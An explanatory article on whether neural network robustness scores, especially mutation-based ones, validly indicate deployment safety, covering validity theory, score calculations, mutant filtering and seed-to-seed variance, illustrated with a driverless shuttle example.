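# Validating neural network robustness metrics as indicators of deployment safety

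## Robustness scores, safety, and what it means to validate a measure

A robustness score is meant to measure how well a neural network keeps giving correct or unchanged answers when its inputs or internal settings are altered. Developers compute these scores before they release a network. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*). Validating a robustness score means checking whether it supports the conclusions people draw from it, especially about safety.

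Suppose a company runs driverless shuttles. Cameras on each shuttle feed a perception network, which labels what is in view as a pedestrian, a vehicle or empty road. Engineers have built a new version of the network with a robustness score of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the version in service. The company now has to judge whether the new version is safer.

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines a neural network as a network of simple processing elements joined by links with adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on example inputs are close to the correct answers. A test set is a collection of labelled examples that developers hold back from training and use to measure how the finished network performs on inputs that were not used in training. Retraining adjusts the weights again, usually with new data. It can change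 weights anywhere in the network, so an update that fixes one mistake may introduce others that nobody thought to check for.

### Accuracy, robustness, test adequacy and safety

Accuracy is the extent to which the network's outputs are correct for its task. On a test set, it is the share of correct answers.

Robustness concerns what happens to those answers under change. ISO/IEC define it as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", which no finite test can establish. Owotogbe and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the system maintains specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. Under this definition, a robustness claim must specify the system, the behaviour, the disturbance and the level that counts as a pass. Evidence of robustness to one disturbance does not establish robustness to another,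 so a shuttle's neural network that copes with sensor noise may still fail in fog.

A network can have one of these properties without the other. A network that answers "empty road" to every image is perfectly robust by any measure that counts changed answers, because noise never changes its answer, but it misses every pedestrian. Some measures avoid this problem by comparing the network's answer on the disturbed image with the correct label instead of with its original answer. Those scores also depend on accuracy, so they can rise after an update even if the network has become no steadier.

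Test adequacy is a test set's ability to reveal a network's faults. Almost any network could get full marks for both accuracy and robustness on a set of two easy images. In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) proposed one way to measure a data set's coverage, which is to count the pairs of conditions that appear in it. With three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, there are 21 possible pairs. One image of a sunny, straight stone road and one of a rainy, curving tarmac road together cover six of them. Cheng and colleagues meant the count mainly for training data, but it works equally well on a test set, and it does not depend on which network is being tested.

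People in the field often use "robustness" and "safety" interchangeably, as Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*. The largest disturbance that an answer can withstand even goes by the name "maximum safety radius". Safety engineers mean something else by the word. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the definitions in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, where safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm arises when a hazard meets a particular operating situation, so exposure to that situation counts too. UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment, and it strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. Roughly, then:

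risk = Σ P(s) × P(failure | s) × harm(s), summed over all situations s

P(s) is how often the situation occurs in use (the full set of these probabilities is the operational profile), P(failure | s) is the chance that the system fails in it, and harm(s) is the expected harm from such a failure. A robustness score bears only on P(failure | s), and only on the network's contribution to it. This is why safety, as used here, is a property of a system in a setting. The same perception network poses a very different level of risk on a warehouse cart at walking pace than on a city street.

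Errors also differ in severity. Cheng and colleagues give the heaviest penalty to mistaking a pedestrian for background and a light one to the reverse, whereas plain accuracy counts each as one error. The rest of the system can also fail when the network is correct. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that crashed into the rear half of a long articulated bus it was following. The vehicle had detected the rear half, but its tracking software had discarded that detection in favour of the front. A car that stops whenever it is unsure avoids crashes but may block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen also report that San Francisco's fire department logged 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency work.

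There are other definitions of safety. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) defines it as minimizing both risk and uncertainty about harms. Including uncertainty is useful when nobody has data on how a new version fails. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that there is no single concise definition. It places robustness under safety with respect to adversaries, which it lists alongside safety with respect to the system's state and to the people around it.

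### Families of robustness measures

ISO/IEC treat the existing methods as partial indicators, each aimed at a different aspect of robustness. The claim that a network scores higher on robustness is therefore incomplete unless the reader knows which family of methods the score comes from.

The most studied family looks for the worst case within a distance. The tester fixes an input and a limit, then searches for the disturbance within that limit that does the most damage. An input altered in this way so that the network errs is an adversarial example. For a single input x and network F, the quantity of interest is the smallest disturbance that changes the answer:

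ρ(F, x) = inf { δ ≥ 0 : F changes its answer somewhere within distance δ of x }

Developers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs in a test set that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The attack can change each pixel only up to a set limit. A limit of 4/255 lets each pixel move by four steps on a brightness scale of 255. An attack that fails proves little, since a stronger one might succeed. Robust accuracy is also an average over inputs, even though it is meant as a worst-case measure, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that a robust accuracy of 90 per cent gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

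A second family asks how the network does on average under disturbances that nobody has chosen to be harmful. Some benchmarks apply blur, rain or changes of brightness at set strengths and report the accuracy that remains. Probabilistic robustness puts the same idea as a probability:

PR(x, γ) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here y is the correct label, and the tester draws δ at random from a chosen distribution within distance γ. If a network fails only in one tiny region near an image, that image fails the worst-case test but may still have a probabilistic robustness close to 1. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained networks on both kinds of measure. Training on adversarial examples generally improved both but somewhat reduced accuracy on undisturbed inputs. Methods aimed at random disturbances kept that accuracy high but sacrificed worst-case robustness. Updating a network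 could therefore improve one measure and worsen the other.

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof that no disturbance within a given distance changes the answer. The proven distance is a lower bound on ρ, and the smallest successful attack gives an upper bound. If a tool proves an image safe up to 2/255 and an attack succeeds at 6/255, ρ lies between those values. Proofs are local and require a lot of computation. In the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a typical property concerns a single image and a single distance. If a tool runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved. Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks compute with rounded numbers,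 so results very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

Mutation-based measures disturb the network instead of the input. An engineer makes many copies of the network, each with one small deliberate fault. Each copy is a mutant, and the rule for making it, such as adding noise to weights or mislabelling part of the training data, is a mutation operator. A test input kills a mutant when the mutant behaves differently from the original on that input. This process produces two scores. The mutation score is the share of mutants, or of mutant and class combinations, that a test set kills, and it grades the test set. The killing score is the share of mutants whose output on one particular input differs from the original network's, and people treat it as a measure of the network's fragility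 on that input. Readers can easily confuse the two when a release report contains only the phrase "mutation results went up", which could mean that the tests are better or that the network seems more fragile.

### What validity means

Psychologists faced this problem long before engineers did, because they had tests of anxiety and intelligence but could not observe either directly. They developed a theory of validity, where validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself.

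*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) gives the example of the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in patients without cancer and the results lead to needless biopsies, but it remains useful for following patients after treatment. Similarly, a robustness score might be a good guide to which images need more training data but a poor guide to whether an update should be released. Cook and Hatala add that "validated" means only that somebody collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable.

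The most direct evidence of validity is agreement with a criterion, an independently measured outcome that the user cares about. For the shuttles, this could be collisions per million kilometres. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call this predictive validity when the outcome is measured after the test and concurrent validity when both are measured at about the same time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the predictive form to AI and asks whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real deployment. Serious collisions are rare, and by the time enough of them have happened, the release decision is long past. Substitutes such as collisions in a simulator are available sooner, but they need to be validated too. Cronbach and Meehl thought a measure could outgrow an imperfect criterion, as thermometers did. The first thermometers could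 be checked only against the human sense of warmth, which is very fallible. They outgrew it because different observers got the same readings and those readings fitted regular laws about melting points and gases.

When no criterion is good enough, evidence has to come from how a score relates to other variables. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same property. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish this from reliability, which is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible. For validity, the methods should be as different as possible. Computing killing scores twice with fresh mutants therefore checks repeatability, while comparing them with the distance at which attacks succeed checks convergence.

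In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. They note that one benchmark may be invalid, or that two may measure different but equally legitimate versions of a vague concept. Worst-case and average robustness could well be two such versions of robustness.

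Validating a score also requires discriminant evidence, which shows that the score differs from measures of other things. If ranking networks by a robustness score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, the score may just be a more laborious way of measuring accuracy. Desai and colleagues found a similar problem with BBQ, a benchmark intended to measure social bias. Model rankings on its accuracy score correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which concerns measures derived from text, treats discriminant and incremental evidence together as the primary diagnostic. Incremental evidence shows what a score adds to simpler measures that are already available.

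Finally, a score should differ between groups that are known to differ. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church that separated church members from people who did not attend. Engineers could similarly train ten copies of a network with foggy images and ten without. If a fog-robustness score cannot separate the two groups, its validity is in serious doubt. Separating them is a fairly easy test, though, because the groups were built to be far apart.

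Evidence that a score separates good networks from bad ones across a wide range does not show that it can separate a model from its updated successor. Cook and Hatala note that reliability is typically lower in more homogeneous groups of learners, because there is less real difference to detect, and a model and its successor form a very homogeneous group.

Messick's two threats to validity help explain why a score goes wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the measure is too narrow, as when a score is based only on random pixel noise but the shuttles also encounter glare and wet lenses. Construct-irrelevant variance means the score varies with something other than the property of interest. For example, retraining might make the network more confident on all inputs, so that fewer mutants change its answers even though it still makes the same mistakes.

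### The chain from score to deployment

The educational measurement theorist Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. As *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes it, the validator first states the intended use of a score and every inference that leads from the score to a decision, and only then weighs the evidence for each. In Cook and Hatala's account Kane's inferences run from a single observation to a score, from there to performance across the whole test domain, then to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. For a mutation-based robustness score and a network update, the chain has more links:

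1. The calculation is explicit: the mutants, the inputs and the rule for what counts as a changed answer are all fixed, and the score has a definite meaning.
2. The score is repeatable. When engineers measure it again and nothing relevant has changed, it moves by less than the difference they want to interpret.
3. The artificial faults in the mutants resemble the faults that real networks have, or at least provoke similar behaviour.
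4. Worse scores go with more errors or with weaker resistance to attack, beyond what accuracy alone would predict.
5. The relation holds for version pairs, so that a change in score between a model and its successor matches a change in independently measured errors.
6. Fewer errors by the network on recorded inputs mean safer behaviour by the whole system, where each output affects what the network sees next.
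7. Behaviour in tests translates into a failure rate in use, given how often each kind of situation occurs there.
8. The reasoning carries over to the type of network at hand, including language models, which produce open-ended text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels.
9. The estimated failure rate, with its uncertainty and the severity of the failures, justifies the decision to deploy.

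How much evidence each link needs depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, so a shuttle driving among pedestrians needs more than a photo-sorting app. Cook and Hatala argue that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, context and group in which it was collected. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly argue that a change in a deployed AI system's model, incoming data or operating conditions can make earlier robustness evidence out of date. Updating the network is one such change, so if the company validated its score on last year's network, it still needs an argument for trusting the score on this year's.

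## How mutation-based scores are calculated

Mutation-based scores are calculated using a procedure that software engineers developed in the 1970s to check the tests of ordinary programs. In that procedure, a mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A tool runs every mutant through the tests that the original program passes. If a mutant passes them all, it survives, and the developers know they need more tests to catch that kind of mistake.

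In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) explain that two hypotheses connect these artificial mistakes to real ones. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct programs, so their real mistakes are small, like the mutants. The coupling effect hypothesis holds that tests able to detect all the simple faults in a program will also detect a large share of the complex ones. Several studies also provide direct evidence that, in ordinary software, mutants are valid substitutes for real faults.

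Neither hypothesis carries over to neural networks automatically. People write the code that starts the training, but the weights are set by an optimisation routine, which does not make the mistakes a programmer makes. Panichella and Liem note that such a routine will never duplicate part of the network during training, although some mutation operators do this. It is also unclear what "close to correct" means for a network. An ordinary program should pass all its tests, whereas a network that fits its training data perfectly has probably fitted the quirks of that data as well. Even a perfect score on a test set does not guarantee that the network behaves as people intend. Human mistakes in machine learning also need not be small. For example, a biased choice of training data can lead to discriminatory decisions even though no single example looks wrong.

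The coupling effect depends on a distinction between simple and complex faults, and nobody has a clear way to draw it for neural networks. Altering a single neuron may have almost no effect or a large one, depending on the neuron's role. Retraining on the same data can produce very different weights, even though it isn't a fault. Engineers therefore have to show by experiment that mutants can stand in for the faults of real networks.

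### From a network to its mutants

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, adapted the procedure to neural networks. Later tools vary the details, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Take a trained network and a labelled test set, and keep only the inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Choose the mutation operators and the strength of each, such as noise on 1 per cent of the weights.
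3. Make the mutants, either by changing the training data or training program and retraining, or by changing the finished network.
4. Discard unsuitable mutants.
5. Run the test inputs on every remaining mutant.
6. Count the kills and turn the count into a score.

DeepMutation has eight pre-training and eight post-training operators. Most of the pre-training operators imitate errors in data collection by duplicating, deleting or reordering training examples, adding noise to them, or giving them wrong labels. The others alter the training program, for example by removing a layer, which is one of the successive groups of neurons that an input passes through.

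The post-training operators act on the trained weights. Gaussian fuzzing replaces a weight w with a random value from a normal distribution centred on w. The user chooses the standard deviation σ, and 99.7 per cent of the new values lie within 3σ of w. Neuron effect blocking sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so that later layers receive nothing from it. Other operators shuffle a neuron's incoming weights, swap two neurons or invert a neuron's signal. Ma and colleagues intended all their operators to help measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human mistakes directly.

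MuNN, another tool from 2018, has five operators, all post-training. They delete or replace neurons, weights, biases (constants that a neuron adds to its input) and activation functions (which turn a neuron's summed input into its output).

*DeepMutation++* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents a successor to DeepMutation that has only post-training operators. It also covers recurrent networks, which read a sequence such as a sentence or a sound recording piece by piece. DeepMutation++ has a Gaussian fuzzing operator too, but it works differently. According to *MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), the tool multiplies the weight by 1 + ε, where ε is random noise, and then forces the result into the range from −1 to 1. If ε falls below −1, the weight changes sign, which is a drastic change. The forced range, however, may limit changes so much that the mutant behaves just like the original.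 A release report that names only the operator therefore omits important information about how the weights were changed.

*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) bases its mutation operators on real faults in deep learning systems, taken from three studies that drew on Stack Overflow questions, GitHub issues and interviews with practitioners. It excludes faults that only crash the program, since any test would catch those. The paper defines 35 operators, all applied before training, and its tool implements 24 of them. One operator removes a chosen percentage of the training data. Others reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, or change the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

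Kim and colleagues returned to finished networks with their own tool, MuFF, because they suspected that existing post-training operators were too aggressive. MuFF's weight inhibitor picks some of the weights at random, 5 per cent by default, and shrinks each of them:

w′ = w × (1 − λ)

The inhibition factor λ ranges from 0, which leaves a weight unchanged, to 1, which sets it to zero. No weight changes sign. The neuron inhibitor scales the outgoing weights of randomly chosen neurons in the same way.

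### Discarding unsuitable mutants

Some mutants provide no information about the tests. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no input can kill it. A trivial mutant is so badly damaged that almost any input kills it. A redundant mutant is killed whenever some other, harder-to-kill mutant is killed, so it raises the count without adding information.

Ma and colleagues excluded any mutant that failed on more than 20 per cent of the test inputs. According to Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues in *TEASMA* (2023), DeepMutation++ applies two filters. It first drops mutants with less than 90 per cent of the original network's accuracy, so if the original is 97 per cent accurate, a mutant must be at least 87.3 per cent accurate. It then drops mutants killed by more than 20 per cent of the inputs. The project page for DeepMutation++ (2019) describes the quality threshold as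 user-specified, so two teams using the same tool may keep different mutants.

DeepCrime uses the training data as its reference, on the grounds that a network is most sensitive to the examples it learned from. If the training data cannot kill a mutant, the tool treats it as probably equivalent. It classes a mutant as trivial if, on average, at least 90 per cent of the training inputs contribute to killing it. When Humbatova and colleagues tested the tool on a handwritten-digit classifier, they found no trivial mutants, but 38 of the 75 killable ones were redundant. The redundancy often came from extreme settings, such as deleting 99 per cent of the training data.

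MuFF searches for good mutants instead of generating many and discarding most. It starts with an operator at medium strength. If the training data kill the resulting mutant, MuFF stores it and tries a weaker setting; otherwise, it tries a stronger one. The search ends close to the weakest setting at which the training data still kill the mutant. MuFF also rejects settings whose effect on accuracy varies too much from one application to the next.

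Fixed thresholds are hard to choose by hand. Kim and colleagues warn that a poor choice can leave DeepMutation++ with no mutants, or with only equivalent ones. In *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when they set DeepMutation to alter more than 5 per cent of a network's neurons. The filter rejected so many mutants that the program ran for days without producing one that passed.

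### Computing cost

Retraining takes by far the most time. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues ran DeepMutation++ and DeepCrime on the same small digit classifier with the same image samples. DeepMutation++ took less than 49 minutes and DeepCrime over 123 hours, more than 150 times as long. DeepCrime has to train every mutant from scratch. It does so 20 times by default because, as *Empirical Evaluation of DL Mutation Operators* (2019) points out, accuracy can drop even when engineers retrain an unaltered network. Humbatova and colleagues had to train networks 13,400 times to evaluate DeepCrime on five systems.

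Kim and colleagues found that, across four systems, making one mutant took an average of 23 seconds with DeepMutation++, 339 seconds with MuFF and 20,545 seconds (nearly six hours) with DeepCrime. Much of the difference between the two post-training tools, DeepMutation++ and MuFF, comes from MuFF's search and its stability check, which DeepMutation++ lacks.

Running the tests also takes a lot of computing time, since even a simple digit classifier has hundreds of mutants and thousands of test images. In *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025) group the mutants that behave alike on a small sample of images and test only one from each group. This saved 28 per cent of the time on average and introduced an error of 0.72 per cent in the mutation score.

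Ghanbari and colleagues found a way to save time without changing the scores. If a mutant's first altered layer is the tenth, its first nine layers produce the same results as the original's, so the tool can compute those results once and reuse them. Across seven networks, this saved 44.5 per cent of the time. In the same comparison, a method that tests only images on which the original network is nearly undecided saved 89 per cent, but its scores were off by 5 per cent on average and by 19 per cent in the worst case. Errors of that size may be acceptable for a quick look at a test set, but the shuttle company's two scores, 0.79 and 0.84, differ by only about 6 per cent.

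### Counting the kills

Let N be the original network, M the set of mutants that remain after filtering, T the test set and C the set of classes. Bars denote the size of a set, so |M| is the number of mutants.

The standard mutation score copies the one for ordinary programs:

standard score = (number of mutants that T kills) / |M|

The test set kills a mutant if it contains at least one input that N classifies correctly and the mutant does not. Ma and colleagues considered this score too blunt for neural networks. A large test set nearly always contains some image that a given mutant gets wrong, so good and mediocre test sets would all score close to 1. They proposed a stricter score that gives credit class by class:

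class-based score = Σ killedClasses(T, m) / (|M| × |C|), summed over all mutants m in M

Here killedClasses(T, m) is the number of classes for which T contains an image that N classifies correctly and m misclassifies. The score is 1 only if the test set catches every mutant on every class.

The killing score belongs to a single input t:

killing score(t) = (number of mutants m with m(t) ≠ N(t)) / |M|

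It needs no correct label, because it compares the mutant's answer only with the original's. If engineers skip the first step and include images that N gets wrong, a mutant that happens to correct one of those errors counts as a kill too. Averaging over the test set gives a fourth score:

average killing score = Σ killing score(t) / |T|, summed over all inputs t in T

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example of how far these scores can diverge. A test set has four images of handwritten digits (3, 5, 3 and 7), and the original network classifies them all correctly. There are two mutants. Mutant 1 gets the first two images wrong, and mutant 2 gets all four wrong.

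| Image | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Killing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 3 (another) | right | wrong | 0.5 |
| 7 | right | wrong | 0.5 |

The test set kills both mutants, so the standard score is 2/2 = 1. Mutant 1 fails on two classes (3 and 5) and mutant 2 on three (3, 5 and 7), so with ten digits the class-based score is (2 + 3) / (2 × 10) = 0.25. The average killing score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. The example illustrates only the arithmetic, since the 20 per cent filter would have removed both mutants.

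The class-based score itself has variants. The four images cover only three digits, so they cannot score above 0.3 under the original formula. Ghanbari and colleagues say they calculate the score as Ma and colleagues do, but they count only the classes that occur in the test set. Their version would give 5 / (2 × 3), or about 0.83, instead of 0.25.

The average killing score can also be calculated mutant by mutant. Mutant 1 changes half of the answers and mutant 2 changes all of them, so the average is again 0.75. When the test set contains only images that the original gets right, the average killing score therefore equals the mutants' average error rate, which Ma and colleagues report separately. The average error rate and the class-based score can rank real test data differently. For one of their digit classifiers, images of the digit 1 produced a higher average error rate than images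 of the digit 2 (3.50 against 1.81 per cent) but a lower class-based score (8.75 against 9.03 per cent). The maximum class-based score for images of a single digit is 10 per cent.

DeepCrime's score counts operator settings instead of individual mutants. For each operator, the score is the proportion of settings killed by the training data that are also killed by the test set. Kim and colleagues, who adopted this score for MuFF, give the example of an operator that adds noise to part of the training data. Suppose the training data kill every mutant with noise on at least 30 per cent of the examples, while the test set kills only those with noise on at least 50 per cent. The score is then (1.0 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.3), or about 0.71. DeepCrime's overall score is the average across operators.

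### Good tests or a fragile network?

Researchers interpret an average killing score of 0.75 either as a strength of the test set, because its images are very good at exposing damaged networks, or as a weakness of the network, because a little damage changes three quarters of its answers.

Humbatova and colleagues used the average killing score to grade test sets when they compared DeepMutation++ with their own tool. The full test sets of four systems scored between 0.059, for a digit classifier, and 0.334, for a network that estimates where a person is looking. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues doubt that the average suits this purpose. It is high only if many of the images each kill most of the mutants, whereas a test set needs just one image to expose a given mutant. The four-image example supports them. If a tester throws away the last two images, the remaining two still kill both mutants,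 so the standard score stays at 1. The class-based score drops from 0.25 to 0.20, as it should, because the set no longer contains a 7. But the average killing score rises from 0.75 to 1, so a tester could improve this grade by deleting every image that kills few mutants.

DeepMutation++ is a tool intended to help assess both test data and the robustness of networks. The project's *Robustness Analysis* page uses the killing score to approximate how vulnerable a network is on a particular input. For recurrent networks, a version of the score applies to parts of an input. The tool disturbs the network while it processes one segment, such as a stretch of a film review, and counts how often the final answer changes. A high count marks that segment as a weak point.

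A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. Making a mutant shifts these boundaries slightly. As Ma and colleagues explain, the closer an image lies to a boundary, the more mutants it is likely to kill. Such an image is a sensitive test, but the network's answer on it is also easy to change. A high score can therefore mean either that the tester picked unusually difficult images or that the network's boundaries are too close to ordinary ones, and a single score for one network and one test set is not enough to tell which.

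Comparing two versions of a network on the same images rules out differences between images as the reason for a change in score, but other explanations remain. Suppose the shuttle company defines its robustness score as one minus the average killing score. The rise from 0.79 to 0.84 then means that the average killing score fell from 0.21 to 0.16. The new network may well be steadier. But anyone who uses the average to grade tests would have to conclude that the same images have become worse at exposing faults. This is also possible because, as Panichella and Liem note, a test set's adequacy can depend on the program under test.

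The operators may also affect the two versions differently. DeepMutation's Gaussian fuzzing adds noise of a fixed size σ. If retraining has made the weights larger overall, the same σ changes them proportionally less, and the new network's score can improve for that reason alone. Operators that change each weight by a percentage, such as MuFF's weight inhibitor, avoid this problem.

Filters can distort the comparison even more. If a tool discards every mutant that fails on more than 20 per cent of the test images, the average killing score on those images cannot exceed 0.20, and the company's robustness score cannot fall below 0.80, so such a tool could not have produced the old network's 0.79. The filter would remove more of a fragile network's mutants, and the mild ones that remained would make the network look almost as steady as a robust one. Filtering makes sense for grading tests, because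 trivial mutants inflate the grade, but it discards some of the most relevant evidence of fragility. A fragility score therefore means little unless the engineers also report how many mutants they rejected.

Researchers validating a mutation-based score therefore have to state first whether it grades test sets or measures fragility, because the two interpretations call for different experiments. To validate a grade for test sets, they would keep the network fixed, vary the test set and check whether sets with higher scores reveal more real faults. To validate a measure of fragility, they would keep the test set fixed and check whether inputs or networks with higher killing scores produce errors more often.

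## How much the scores vary when nothing has changed

Retraining a network on the same data changes its weights, its mistakes and its robustness score. The shuttle company cannot interpret the rise from 0.79 to 0.84 until it knows how much retraining alone usually changes the score.

Most of the variation comes from random choices during training. The program starts from random weights, shuffles the training examples and often distorts the images slightly at random. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so training with the same seeds should repeat the same choices. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that pairs of networks trained with entirely different seeds differed on about 8.5 per cent of predictions.

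Fixing the random seeds does not always make training runs identical. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), runs with the same starting weights and the same order of examples still produced different networks because the graphics processor added randomness. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), this low-level randomness can matter as much as starting from new weights.

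Such tiny causes matter because training amplifies them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly and trained both further with identical random choices. Changing a single weight made the copies diverge if it was done early in training, but not later. Networks already trained at length on other data were far more stable, although this varied between tasks. A model updated from its old weights may therefore vary less than one retrained from scratch.

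Robustness can vary much more than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At one disturbance size, a verification tool could prove an average of 54.3 per cent of 100 images robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. In the 11 papers on provable robustness that Le and Cao surveyed, the largest improvement was 9.85 points, and no paper gave confidence intervals. Comparing that improvement with the 28.9-point deviation is somewhat unfair, because Le and Cao did not train their own networks for provable robustness, and networks trained that way may vary less.

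Even the ranking of two methods can depend on the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two ways of protecting openly released models against harmful retraining, using a harm score where lower is better. In one test, the first method scored 15.74 and the second 27.47 on the first seed. The next two seeds reversed the order, with the first method scoring 44.35 and 36.91 and the second 24.61 and 24.57.

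### When chance counts as a kill

Suppose engineers delete 5 per cent of the training data, retrain the network and find an image that the original network gets right and the retrained one, called a mutant, gets wrong. Under the standard definition, that image kills the mutant. But a network retrained on the full data would probably also get some image wrong that the original gets right.

Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, therefore defined killing statistically. Engineers train both the original and the mutant n times and measure the accuracy of every copy on test data. The test data kill the mutant only if the two groups of accuracies meet both of these conditions:

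p < 0.05 and d ≥ 0.2

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect. Cohen's d measures the size of the effect:

d = (mean accuracy of originals − mean accuracy of mutants) / standard deviation of accuracy within the groups

Jahangirova and Tonella used 20 or 25 runs for each mutation setting and compared their statistical test with fixed limits on the loss of accuracy. For one classifier of small colour photographs, they gave random wrong labels to part of one class. With 5 or 10 per cent of the labels changed, some single runs crossed the 1 per cent limit although the test found no kill. With 25 per cent changed, the test did find a kill, but only 24 per cent of the single runs crossed the limit, so most single runs would have missed it.

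DeepCrime uses the same rule with 20 trainings on each side and a minimum d of 0.5. With so few runs, a difference must be roughly 0.6 standard deviations for p to fall below 0.05, so the higher minimum matters only with more runs. The minimum also does little to exclude trivial differences. If a digit classifier's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points between runs, 0.6 standard deviations is about four images in 10,000.

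Humbatova and colleagues apply the same approach to single inputs. An input's killing probability is the share of paired runs in which the original model gets it right and the mutant gets it wrong. Twenty paired runs give only a rough estimate. If the original is right and the mutant wrong in 10 of them, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.67.

### A probability instead of a verdict

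The statistical rule's result still depends on which 20 copies the engineers happen to train. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained 200 unaltered copies of a digit classifier and 200 copies of each of five mutants with part of the training data missing. They then repeatedly drew 20 unaltered copies and 20 others and applied DeepCrime's rule.

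| Training data deleted | Share of comparisons that gave a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| 3.12% | 0.13 |
| 9.29% | 0.45 |
| 12.38% | 0.47 |
| 18.57% | 0.85 |
| 30.93% | 1.00 |

In the first row, the rule sometimes mistakes a network for a mutant of itself. A test with a limit of p < 0.05 does this about one time in 20 by design, though Tambon and colleagues consider it a serious problem. The middle rows are more troubling, because with 9.29 per cent of the data missing, two teams following the same procedure would reach opposite verdicts about half the time. DeepCrime's published copies gave a kill at 9.29 per cent but none at 12.38 per cent, even though the second mutant had lost more data.

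The alternative that Tambon and colleagues propose is to estimate the probability π that a comparison gives a kill. They start by treating every value of π as equally likely. If k of N comparisons give a kill, the updated distribution is

π ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k)

Tambon and colleagues repeat the calculation on 100 random resamples of the trained copies and average the resulting distributions. They then check whether the average is closer to the distribution for a mutant that is always killed or one that is never killed. Under this method, there was no evidence either way for the mutants with 9.29 and 12.38 per cent of the data missing. That seems to represent the evidence more honestly than counting one as killed and the other as surviving. The cut-offs for weak and strong evidence are partly arbitrary, as they acknowledge.

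The method also takes a lot of computation. They trained 200 copies per mutant, ten times DeepCrime's default, and found that the estimates varied much more with smaller samples. In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) try to avoid retraining by training a separate network to predict how a given training fault would change the weights. Its predictions only partially reproduced the mutants' behaviour on nine networks that were not in its training data.

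### When more tests lower the score

Adding tests should never make a test set worse at killing mutants, a property software engineers call monotonicity. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) showed in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* that DeepCrime's rule lacks this property. The rule compares the two groups' average accuracies over the whole test set, so adding images that both groups get right, or both get wrong, shrinks the difference between them. In an experiment with handwritten digits and a mutant trained with a different batch size, 800 images killed the mutant, but adding another 100 left it alive, which would have lowered the mutation score.

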